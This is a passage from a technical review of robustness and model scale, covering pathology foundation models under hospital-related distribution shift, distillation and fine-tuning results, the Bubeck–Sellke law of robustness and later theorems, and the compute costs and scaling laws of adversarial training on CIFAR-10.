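Two studies published in 2026 found less benefit from scale. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (July 2026) compared twelve pathology models on four datasets. They altered the test tiles in eleven ways, including noise, blur and changes of stain, and searched within a set limit for the version of each change that caused the largest error. The correlation between a model's parameter count and its robustness to these changes was between 0.15 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. Robustness improved modestly from small to medium-sized models and stopped improving between 300 and 600 million parameters.

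They also tested each model on groups of tiles that looked unlike those used to train its classifier. Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-Optimus models lost about 0.07 on average in AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Some smaller models and older convolutional networks lost up to 0.36. But across all the models, the correlation between size and AUC was only 0.22 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.096).

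These results concern the number of parameters, so they don't contradict the PathoROB correlation of 0.692, which concerns the amount of training data. A model with more parameters can be trained on less data. Prov-GigaPath, for example, has over a billion parameters but only 171,000 training slides, while Virchow2 has 632 million parameters and 3.1 million slides.

*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, September 2026) challenges the benefit of training data more directly. In each question, the model sees three tiles and has to decide which of the other two is more like the first. One shows the same kind of tissue as the first but comes from a different slide or hospital, while the other shows a different kind of tissue from the same slide or hospital. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

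The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three datasets in which the matching tile came from a different slide. The first three models are pathology models. DINOv2 was trained on ordinary photographs, and the last two are general-purpose language models that accept images.

| Model | HER2ST (breast) | CCTGS (colon) | TIGER (breast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 46 | 72 | 20 |
| UNI2 | 46 | 59 | 19 |
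| Virchow2 | 46 | 71 | 23 |
| DINOv2 | 55 | 60 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 75 | 35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57 | 64 | 46 |

Virchow2 had far more training slides than the other two pathology models, but it did only about as well as one of them, Midnight. On TIGER, all three usually picked the wrong tissue from the same slide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more data does not solve the problem and blame the training objective.

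The advantage of the language models is harder to interpret. Their prompt included instructions to compare cells and tissue structure and to ignore differences in staining, and the pathology models had no equivalent. The language models also scored below 50% on TIGER. Their results show only that training on more slides was not the best route to this ability, not that large-scale training is unnecessary, since the language models themselves learned from huge general datasets.

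The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement about data. In the HERO comparison, the index rose by 0.29 between 60,000 and 350,000 slides but by only 0.10 between 350,000 and 3.1 million, a proportionally larger increase in data. PathoROB included weak early models as well as strong recent ones, which makes a trend easier to see. Zhang and colleagues tested only five pathology models, all fairly strong.

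How robust a model appears also depends on the measure. Phikon-v2 had the lowest ratio among the models that de Jong and colleagues highlighted, and its PathoROB index on Camelyon was just 0.019, yet Yajnik and colleagues place it among the models most robust to altered pictures. Both findings can be right, because the index compares tiles using all the features, including those that reflect the hospital. A classifier trained on the same features can give the hospital-related ones little weight, at least when they do not help predict the diagnosis.

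Ebbert and Della Corte found a similar mismatch in prostate cancer. They trained classifiers to tell healthy tissue from different grades of cancer, using tiles from eight slides, and tested them on a ninth. HistoEncoder, a model of about 85 million parameters trained only on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy, 59.7%, but its features also identified the slide a tile came from more accurately than any other model's. Virchow2 scored 47.2%, below Virchow's 50.8%, despite twice the training data and a better robustness index. The test used only nine slides, all from one hospital, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models, but it does show that a model can classify new slides relatively well even when its features strongly reflect which slide a tile came from.

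More varied training data could also explain some of the apparent benefit of larger datasets. A developer who collects more slides will often collect them from more laboratories and scanners, which directly reduces the shift. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that, on ordinary diagnostic tasks, the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume. If the same is true of robustness, adding a million slides from one hospital might improve it only slightly.

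Training on more pathology slides may even strengthen the traces of the hospital in a model's features. Grisi and colleagues included a version of DINOv2 as a control, and its index on Camelyon was 0.561. UNI, which was trained on 100,000 pathology slides, scored 0.108. UNI's features were better than DINOv2's for detecting tumours (98% accuracy compared with 92%), but also for identifying the hospital (99.9% compared with 91%). Pathology training had apparently made UNI's features capture fine details of both the tissue and the way the laboratory had prepared it.

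### Smaller models that match larger ones

Distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher, is one way to get a robust model with fewer resources. In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues at the companies Owkin and Bioptimus distilled H-Optimus-0, which has 1.1 billion parameters, into H0-mini, which has 86 million. They used about 6,000 public slides for the distillation.

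H0-mini is about 13 times smaller than its teacher, H-Optimus-0, but has nearly the same average PathoROB index (0.814 versus 0.811). H0-mini did clearly better on Grisi and colleagues' margin. On Camelyon, 18% of tiles had a margin of zero or below for H0-mini, compared with 31.5% for H-Optimus-0. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that H0-mini also beat larger models on PLISM, a test that uses the same tissue under different stains and scanners.

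This is good evidence that a robust pathology model does not need a billion parameters when it is in use. It is less clear why the student can be more robust than its teacher. A small model may have less capacity to copy every detail of the teacher's features, including traces of which laboratory a slide came from, but these comparisons don't test that explanation.

Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026) used a smaller student in *DistillPath*, with 22 million parameters. They started from a small pathology model made by the company kaiko and trained it to match one of four teachers, including H0-mini, Virchow2 and H-Optimus-0. Training used 6,000 public slides and took 24–29 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

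All four students improved on the original small model, both on PLISM and on two sets of ordinary pathology tasks. The best student averaged 0.795 across seven classification and segmentation tasks, up from 0.764 for the original. Its teacher, Virchow2, averaged 0.810 but has about 29 times as many parameters and takes more than 25 times as long to process a tile. The largest teacher, H-Optimus-0, produced the student with the lowest average on these tasks, so larger teachers did not always produce better students. Most of these results measure accuracy on standard tests, so the evidence that DistillPath is robust is weaker than the evidence for H0-mini.

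### Fine-tuning away the hospital's traces

Fine-tuning can also make an existing model more robust without making it larger. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models with the same method, without using diagnostic labels. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Parameters | Index before | Index after |
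|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 86 million | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Phikon-v2 | 300 million | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| H0-mini | 86 million | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Over 1 billion | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| UNI2 | 681 million | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| Midnight-12k | 1.1 billion | 0.759 | 0.924 |

After fine-tuning, the number of training slides made little difference among the larger models. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA, a public archive of cancer samples, scored slightly higher than Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million slides. One of PathoROB's datasets also comes from TCGA, which could favour Midnight-12k, but the model's score on Camelyon also rose, from 0.478 to 0.907. Model size may still matter, since the four lowest scores after fine-tuning all belonged to models with at most 300 million parameters,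 although fine-tuned H0-mini beat Virchow2 without fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, clusters of Phikon-v2's features on the Camelyon dataset matched the hospitals fairly well but had no relation to whether the tissue was cancerous. Fine-tuning reversed this. None of the dataset's five hospitals had supplied slides for the fine-tuning, so the model had not just learned to ignore those hospitals.

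Making the models ignore differences between laboratories mostly preserved useful information about the tissue. Average scores on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose for all ten models, from 54.9 to 56.6 overall. Nine of the ten improved at predicting gene activity. H0-mini got slightly worse on one set of tile-level tasks.

Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, a company that releases fine-tuned models, so they have an interest in the method succeeding. They acknowledge that the index does not directly measure accuracy on a given task under distribution shift. A method designed to remove differences between laboratories could raise the index more than it raises accuracy at a new hospital. Testing diagnoses at new hospitals would show whether it does.

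*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) supports the main result with a contrastive training objective, the type used for CLIP. The average index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model tested, and the models again converged on about 0.9. On TCGA, neighbouring tiles became slightly less likely to share the same tissue or cancer type, but this decline was much smaller than the gain in robustness.

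Some methods change even less of the model. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using strongly altered images, and the resulting features had fewer traces of their source dataset. Other methods standardise the colours of the slides or correct the features afterwards, without retraining. BIFOLD reports that such corrections can substantially reduce errors caused by the hospital but do not eliminate them.

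Filiot and colleagues offer a possible reason. In H-Optimus-0, changing the scanner seemed to move all the features in roughly the same direction, which a simple correction should be able to reverse. But fine-tuning improved the features throughout much of the network, as measured by how well the model matched images of the same tissue from different scanners. The fine-tuned model reached a given level of performance about eight layers earlier than the original, and its final score was higher. This suggests that correcting only the final features may leave part of the problem in place.

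All of these methods start from models that took a lot of compute to train. DistillPath took 29 hours on one processor, compared with roughly 7,700 processor-hours for HERO, but its figure excludes the training of both the teacher and the small model that became the student. The methods that need less compute therefore show that a hospital can use a small, robust model and that developers can improve an existing one without collecting millions more slides, but not that anyone could have built these models without large-scale pretraining at some stage.

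## The theorem that smooth fitting needs many parameters

A mathematical proof can show that no small model would do as well as the large ones, if its assumptions hold, whereas experiments can only test models that someone has trained. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy training data smoothly than just to fit them.

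Smooth here means having a small Lipschitz constant. If the constant is L, moving an input by a distance δ changes the output by at most Lδ. With L = 2, an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2.

The theorem applies to models with p parameters and n training examples, where each input consists of d numbers. With high probability, every model that fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow has

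Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's training error is below σ². About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels, but with p ≈ n the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. To stop the constant from growing with d, a model needs about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

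### Label noise, isoperimetry and bounded weights

The first assumption is that the labels are noisy, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. Suppose labels are +1 or −1 and a random 10% of them are wrong. For an input whose true label is +1, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its expected error is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, so σ² = 0.36. A model with a training error of 0.36 may have learned only the true pattern. The theorem covers only models with a training error well below 0.36, which must have matched some of the wrong labels.

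The theorem depends on noise in the data. Without noise, a tiny model could fit any number of examples if the true pattern were simple and smooth, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs.

The second assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. It requires every smooth function to be nearly constant on almost all of them. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L and any distance t,

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

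where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 have this property. In 10,000 dimensions, the first coordinate of such a point can be anything from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. Suitably scaled normal distributions also qualify, as do mixtures of a limited number of qualifying distributions. Nobody has shown that photographs or text do.

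The third assumption is that the weights are not extremely large and that a small change in them makes only a limited change in the output. Without these limits, a single weight with enough digits could select any of an enormous number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that works this way with one adjustable parameter. For up to 2^d/100 examples, it can match at least three quarters of a set of random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5. At 2^d/100 examples, the formula with p = 1 would require a constant that grows exponentially with d. The network shows why the theorem needs the third assumption, but it is not a practical design, because it uses a very strange activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input) that Bubeck and Sellke could not write down explicitly.

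### Why a small smooth model cannot fit the noise

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow when the labels are purely random, +1 or −1. To fit them, a function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data, has to equal +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the other half. Its average value is at least 1 away from one of these two numbers. By isoperimetry, f is that far from its average on only a tiny fraction of inputs, at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). To fit the data, f has to be that far from its average on about n/2 independent examples, so the probability that it fits is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

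A model can represent many functions, and each one has a chance of fitting. With N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most

N × exp(−nd/L²) = exp( ln N − nd/L² )

which is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A network with adjustable weights can represent infinitely many functions, but most are almost identical to others. With p bounded weights, a finite collection of functions comes close enough to all of them, and the logarithm of its size is about p times a logarithmic factor. So p has to be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

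As a rough example, a model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^16,000 functions, or about e^11,090. If they all have a Lipschitz constant L of 1, each fits 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions with probability of about e^−100,000, so almost certainly none of them does. If L = 10, the probability is about e^−1,000, and the argument no longer rules out a fit. Nor does it rule out a fit with L = 1 if the model has 10,000 parameters, because the maximum number of functions is then about e^110,900. The threshold is lower than nd = 100,000 parameters because of the logarithmic factor, which is about 11 here.

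When the labels combine a true pattern with noise, the same argument applies to the noise. Bubeck and Sellke show that if a model's training error is ε below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. The average product of each output and the noise in its label is at least ε/4. Any single smooth function is very unlikely to correlate with the noise this strongly, and a small model has too few functions for any of them to be likely to do so.

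The proof covers every possible setting of the weights, so a better training algorithm cannot get around the bound.

### About nd parameters are enough

The theorem grew out of a conjecture about two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) proposed a bound of √(n/k) for a network with k neurons. This agrees with the later formula because each neuron has about d weights, so p ≈ kd. Fitting n random labels takes about n/d neurons, while fitting them smoothly would take about n, or one neuron per example.

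The same paper has a simple construction that shows why n neurons are enough. Suppose that the inputs are random points x₁, x₂, … on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions. Any two of them are then almost perpendicular. The network is

f(x) = Σᵢ 10 yᵢ × max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9)

At the example xᵢ, the product xᵢ·x is 1, so neuron i outputs 10 × 0.1 × yᵢ = yᵢ, the correct label. The other neurons output zero because each responds only to inputs very close to its own example. The network has about nd parameters, and its Lipschitz constant is 10 however many examples there are.

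Bubeck and Sellke also construct smaller models by first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions, which brings the examples closer together and makes the function steeper. The resulting Lipschitz constant is of order √(nd/p), so nobody can improve the bound by more than constants and logarithmic factors without adding assumptions.

Smoothness also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The two-layer construction fits all the training data smoothly but is useless for prediction, because it outputs zero for almost every new input.

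### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. If the effective dimension is 50, then nd is 60,000 × 50 = 3 million. For a network with 3 million parameters, √(nd/p) is 1. For one with 300,000 parameters, it is √10, so the lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 3.2 times as high.

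Effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give estimates of roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compare this range with earlier experiments on adversarial training, in which robust MNIST networks appeared between about 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The estimates match these results only loosely, but they are much closer than the tens of thousands of parameters that the old rule of one per example would suggest.

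The factor of 3.2 compares lower bounds rather than actual networks. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the theorem with explicit constants, so the bound itself can be calculated. For the MNIST network with 300,000 parameters, it is at most about 0.003, even with c = 1 and the most favourable values for the noise and the weights. Any function that outputs +1 and −1 at two points on a sphere of radius 1 already needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the calculated bound adds nothing. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and better ones may exist, but for now the theorem shows how the bound scales without giving an informative value for a particular network.

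ImageNet has 14 million images, each made up of about 200,000 numbers. Bubeck and Sellke put the effective dimension at about a hundredth of that 200,000 and multiply it by the number of images to estimate that a good robust model might need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility that there were no good robust models simply because the networks were too small.

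They call this discussion highly speculative and list several problems with it:

- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. One estimate that they cite for ImageNet is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 14 million × 40 = 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. However, data that vary only slightly can behave as if they had more dimensions, so this figure may be too low.
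- The noise level is also unknown. They tentatively treat it as the error rate of reasonably good models, which for MNIST is a few percent.
- The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images.
- The theorem limits the total distance that an input moves, while the experiments limited the change to each pixel.

The estimate also depends on the number of images. Using the standard training set of 1.28 million images instead of 14 million would divide it by about eleven.

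### Data without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the assumption about the inputs, except that they must lie in a region of limited size. They kept the other two assumptions and proved that

Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × ε × √(n/p)

up to logarithmic factors. The factor d has disappeared, so this bound leaves room for smooth fits with only about n parameters. It does not contradict the original theorem. A bound for every distribution has to hold for the easiest ones as well, and the stronger bound still applies when the inputs satisfy isoperimetry.

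If real photographs are closer to the easy distributions, the requirement of nd parameters could be far too high. Wu and colleagues write that networks with 10 million to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly, about a thousand times fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate. The two papers evidently use different standards of robustness.

Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for models of any size, with weights of any size:

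Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × ε × n^(1/d)

As more examples fill the same region, they get closer together, and a model that fits different noisy labels on close neighbours has to be steep between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that very large datasets can hurt robustness and suggest that removing training data may sometimes help.

That advice has little support at realistic sizes. With the constants in their theorem, the bound cannot exceed 1 unless n is above 768^d, which is more than 10²⁸ examples in only ten dimensions. They also show that too little data can be a problem, because for some distributions a smooth model needs exponentially many examples in d to predict well on new inputs.

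### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

The original conjecture set no limit on the weights, so the 2021 theorem did not settle it. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for activation functions made of straight pieces, including ReLU, max(0, t), one of the most common.

A two-layer ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, with at most one crease per neuron. The function's slope changes at each crease. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the slope in any direction stays between −L and L, so it can change by at most 2L. Creases in different places cannot cancel each other out everywhere, so each crease has a limited strength, however large the weights that produce it. Shmalo could then count the possible functions by their creases instead of their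 weights, and the rest of the proof is similar to the earlier one.

This also means the bound depends on the number of distinct creases in the function, not the number of neurons. A thousand neurons that all produce the same crease count as one crease.

Shmalo checked the result by training small networks on 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, with random labels. The training method penalised steep functions to favour smooth fits.

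| Neurons | Estimated Lipschitz constant | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

With 16 times as many neurons, √(n/k) fell by a factor of four, but the estimated constant fell by only 14%. Training may have missed smoother solutions, especially for the larger networks. Either way, having enough parameters for a smooth fit did not make the trained networks much smoother.

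The conjecture is still open for smooth activation functions, except in special cases such as networks with very few neurons. Nobody knows whether the logarithmic factor is necessary.

### Classifiers and error on new data

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides the constant by 100 without changing any of the network's decisions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. It proves that if a classifier fits noisy labels, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. Keeping the average input well away from the decision boundary therefore also takes about nd parameters.

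The proof covers finite collections of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. A related result covers networks with continuous weights. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy, as the theory suggests.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their theorem relates to error on new inputs under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked on this question. Suppose that an attacker can move each input by at most ρ. If the ordinary training error is R, the training error under attack is at most

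(√R + Lρ)²

With R = 0.09, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this is (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16. But if the noise level is 0.25, the expected error on new data is at least 0.25 even without an attack. A smooth model that has fitted the noise can therefore look much more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

More and colleagues used this gap to derive two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The bound for all smooth functions together has order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues' second bound. The bound for functions with a small error under attack also depends on ρ. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so the work does not show that larger models have lower error on new inputs under attack.

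### Four extensions

Peter relaxed four assumptions of the original theorem, one at a time.

The first extension allows inputs for which large deviations are more common than isoperimetry permits. These include log-concave distributions, a broad family with a single peak, for which the bound is weaker by a factor that depends on the logarithm of d. The bound keeps the same form, but the theorem covers only models with at most about 16 parameters per training example. If d is much larger than 16, this excludes models with nd parameters, so the theorem can show that fairly small models are not smooth, but it can't show that smooth fitting requires nd parameters. Peter also proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

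The second covers data from several groups, some of which satisfy isoperimetry with a much larger constant c than others. The original theorem would have to use the largest constant, while Peter's theorem uses the average, given enough examples, so one unusual group among many weakens the bound much less.

The third covers models with K outputs instead of one. The bound on the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared Lipschitz constants does not weaken as K grows. The bound on the model's ordinary Lipschitz constant weakens by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input.

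The fourth extension allows each input to depend on the one before, as successive sensor readings do. The bound stays the same if there are enough examples. But the overall distribution of inputs must stay fixed over time, so the extension does not cover data that drift.

### Stopping before the model fits the noise

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to leave the noise unfitted. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers could stop training when the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks. In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, a model with a training error of 0.36 can be as small as the true pattern allows.

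Developers rarely know the noise level, so they have to use a validation set to decide when to stop training. Stopping early does not guarantee a smooth model, but the theorem no longer rules out a small model being smooth.

Sanyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that fitting wrong labels matters for distribution shift too. Higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy only among networks that had fitted every wrong label in their training data.

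### Why distillation does not avoid the bound

The bound also applies to a small student model distilled from a large teacher. A teacher with nd parameters could fit the noisy labels smoothly, and the student could have far fewer parameters. But the bound holds for every setting of the student's weights, including the one distillation produces. If the student copies the teacher closely enough to fit the noise too, it cannot be as smooth as the teacher.

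Using the teacher to choose the student's structure helps only slightly. The exact bound contains the number of parameters, p, multiplied by a logarithm. If developers keep s of a large network's P weights and set the rest to zero, Bubeck and Sellke show that p becomes s and that the freedom to choose which weights to keep adds ln P to the logarithm. For a network with a billion weights, ln P is about 21. If the logarithm was already around 20, this freedom roughly doubles the product and lowers the bound by a factor of about 1.4. Cutting the number of weights a thousandfold, by comparison, raises the bound by a factor of about 32. Peter reports that Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) refined this result with a parameter count that includes how much the choice of weights reveals about the training data.

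The small distilled pathology models are not counterexamples to the theorem, because their training did not require them to fit noisy diagnoses. A student model can be both small and smooth if it learns the teacher's broad pattern but not the teacher's fit to individual wrong labels.

### What follows for distribution shift

The theorem shows only that a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many parameters, and such a fit differs from robustness to distribution shift in several ways.

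A small Lipschitz constant protects against small changes to the input, but many natural shifts are large. Daytime and night-time pictures of the same street can differ as much in their pixel values as daytime pictures of two different streets. A model that distinguishes the two streets must change its output over that distance, so smoothness alone cannot guarantee the right answer at night.

A smooth model can also rely on the wrong feature. A Waterbirds classifier whose output depends only on the average colour of the background could have a very small Lipschitz constant, and it would still misclassify waterbirds on land. Smoothness also does not help when label frequencies or correct answers change.

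On the other hand, a model with a large Lipschitz constant may do well under a natural shift. The constant depends on the model's steepest point, which an attacker may look for but ordinary inputs may never come near. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the training data with an exponentially small average squared slope, so their theorem has no equivalent for that average. This is one reason to keep attacks separate from natural shifts. Another is Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to one hardly correlated with robustness to the other.

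Having many parameters does not guarantee even smoothness. According to Peter, Bombari and colleagues (2023) proved that in one high-dimensional setting, random-feature models remain sensitive to small changes in their inputs at every size. These models train only a final layer on top of fixed random combinations of the inputs, much like the classifiers in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments. In the same setting, a different kind of model became robust with about nd parameters, so the model's design mattered as well as its size.

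The theorems for classifiers do not close these gaps. Von Berg and colleagues state that their results give no explicit bounds on out-of-distribution error. They cite some theoretical work in which extra parameters help under a shift and some in which they hurt.

Adding parameters lowers the theorem's bound, but adding noisy examples raises it. If the training set doubles and the same network still fits the noise, the bound rises by a factor of about 1.4. More data may still make the model more accurate or let it learn the true pattern without fitting the noise, but the theorem does not cover those benefits.

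It is doubtful that the theorem applies to large language models. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why these models work well on new text, because the models have enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. But the model in the European Commission's example trained on about 870 tokens per parameter. A model generally needs about as many parameters as examples to fit most of the noise in them, so this model probably fitted little of the noise in its data. If so, the theorem gives no reason to think the model is too small to be smooth.

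## Adversarial training of image and language classifiers

Adversarial training is the usual way developers try to make a network robust to attacks, whatever its size. They alter the training inputs so that the network fails on them, then train it to give the correct answers.

### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss L. Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss after the worst allowed change δ to each input x:

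minimum over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here y is the correct label and b is the limit on the change. The most common test uses CIFAR-10 pictures and allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes matter. If its score is w·x, changing each input value by at most b can lower the score by as much as b × Σ|wᵢ|. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.01 and b is 8/255, or about 0.031, the score can fall by 0.96. To still classify the changed pictures correctly, the classifier must either score correct labels above 0.96 or put less total weight on its inputs.

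Deep networks have no formula for the most harmful change to a picture, so training has to search for that change and can miss it. A network may look robust against the search its developers used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Researchers usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

### Why each update takes nine times the compute

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts the operations in one common version of adversarial training, which searches for each harmful change in ten steps. The table's unit is one forward pass, which is a single run of the network on a picture.

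| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten search steps, each with a forward pass and a partial backward pass | 20 |
| Output for the original picture, for use in the search | 1 |
| Outputs for the original and altered pictures, for use in the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for both pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary update takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and an adversarial training update takes about nine times that. The backward passes in the search for adversarial images take only half the usual compute because they calculate how the loss depends on the image, not on the weights.

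By the same count, searching in one step instead of ten would take as much compute as 9 forward passes, or three times as much as ordinary training. Fast methods of this kind can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10, and a safeguard that prevented this in all four runs tested. With the safeguard, a small ResNet-18 had 50.44% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 50.51% for a network trained with a multi-step search. Using nine times the compute is therefore not always necessary. But the best CIFAR-10 networks are far more robust than this, and the experiment does not show that fast training would work as well for them.

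### A scaling law with a term for data quality

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make more. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. Almost every picture appeared only once in a training run.

They also varied the quality of the pictures, which they measured with FID, a distance between a collection of generated pictures and a collection of real ones. Lower is better, and their generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. One of their fitted formulas for the loss of a network with N parameters and D training pictures is

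loss = A / N^α + B × (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E × (1 + FID)^ε

where the letters other than N and D are fitted constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but neither affects the third. Poor pictures increase the third term, so no quantity of them can fully make up for their quality. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the fitted third term was 0.56, compared with 0.48 for hypothetical perfect pictures. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on pictures from two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

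With good images, the formula implies that ten times more compute should go into a network about 3.0 times larger and a dataset about 3.3 times larger, so the two should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network 5.4 times larger and a dataset only 1.9 times larger for the same increase in compute, because additional poor images help less.

### A record network that was too large

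When Bartoldson and colleagues began their study, a leading CIFAR-10 network had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their formulas implied that a smaller network trained on more images would be more accurate for the same compute. They tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters on the same compute budget, and it reached 71.59%.

Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet networks might be failing because they were too small. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a larger network can be the wrong choice when compute is limited. This does not contradict their theorem, which sets no limit on compute. The formula also predicts that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, and the smaller network then needs less compute every time someone uses it.

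The researchers then used more compute, over 10²¹ operations, to train a larger network on 500 million images, about 300 million of them unique. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

This 2024 result was still the record in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the network first on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. A modified version of the network, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

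Even the record network was less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary networks, which get more than 99% of them right. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *VanillaBench* (2026), networks robust to changes within the same limit got between 82% and 94% of unaltered pictures right. They were also substantially less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

### The predicted ceiling and the pictures behind it

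The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times the compute used for their record-setting network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, and the estimate assumes the same type of network and training method. A more efficient method could lower it enormously. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up this method is impractical, but it does not show that robustness needs 10³⁰ operations.

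To find out why accuracy might level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their record-setting network misclassified under attack. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered pictures. The team members got about 64% right on average. They did much better on the originals, so the attack had made the pictures harder for people too.

The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 no longer clearly showed what their label described. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, often because the picture now seemed to show a different object.

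| Test pictures | Record network (%) | Estimated human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71 | 90.46 |
| Without the 727 invalid pictures | 79.49 | 96.46 |

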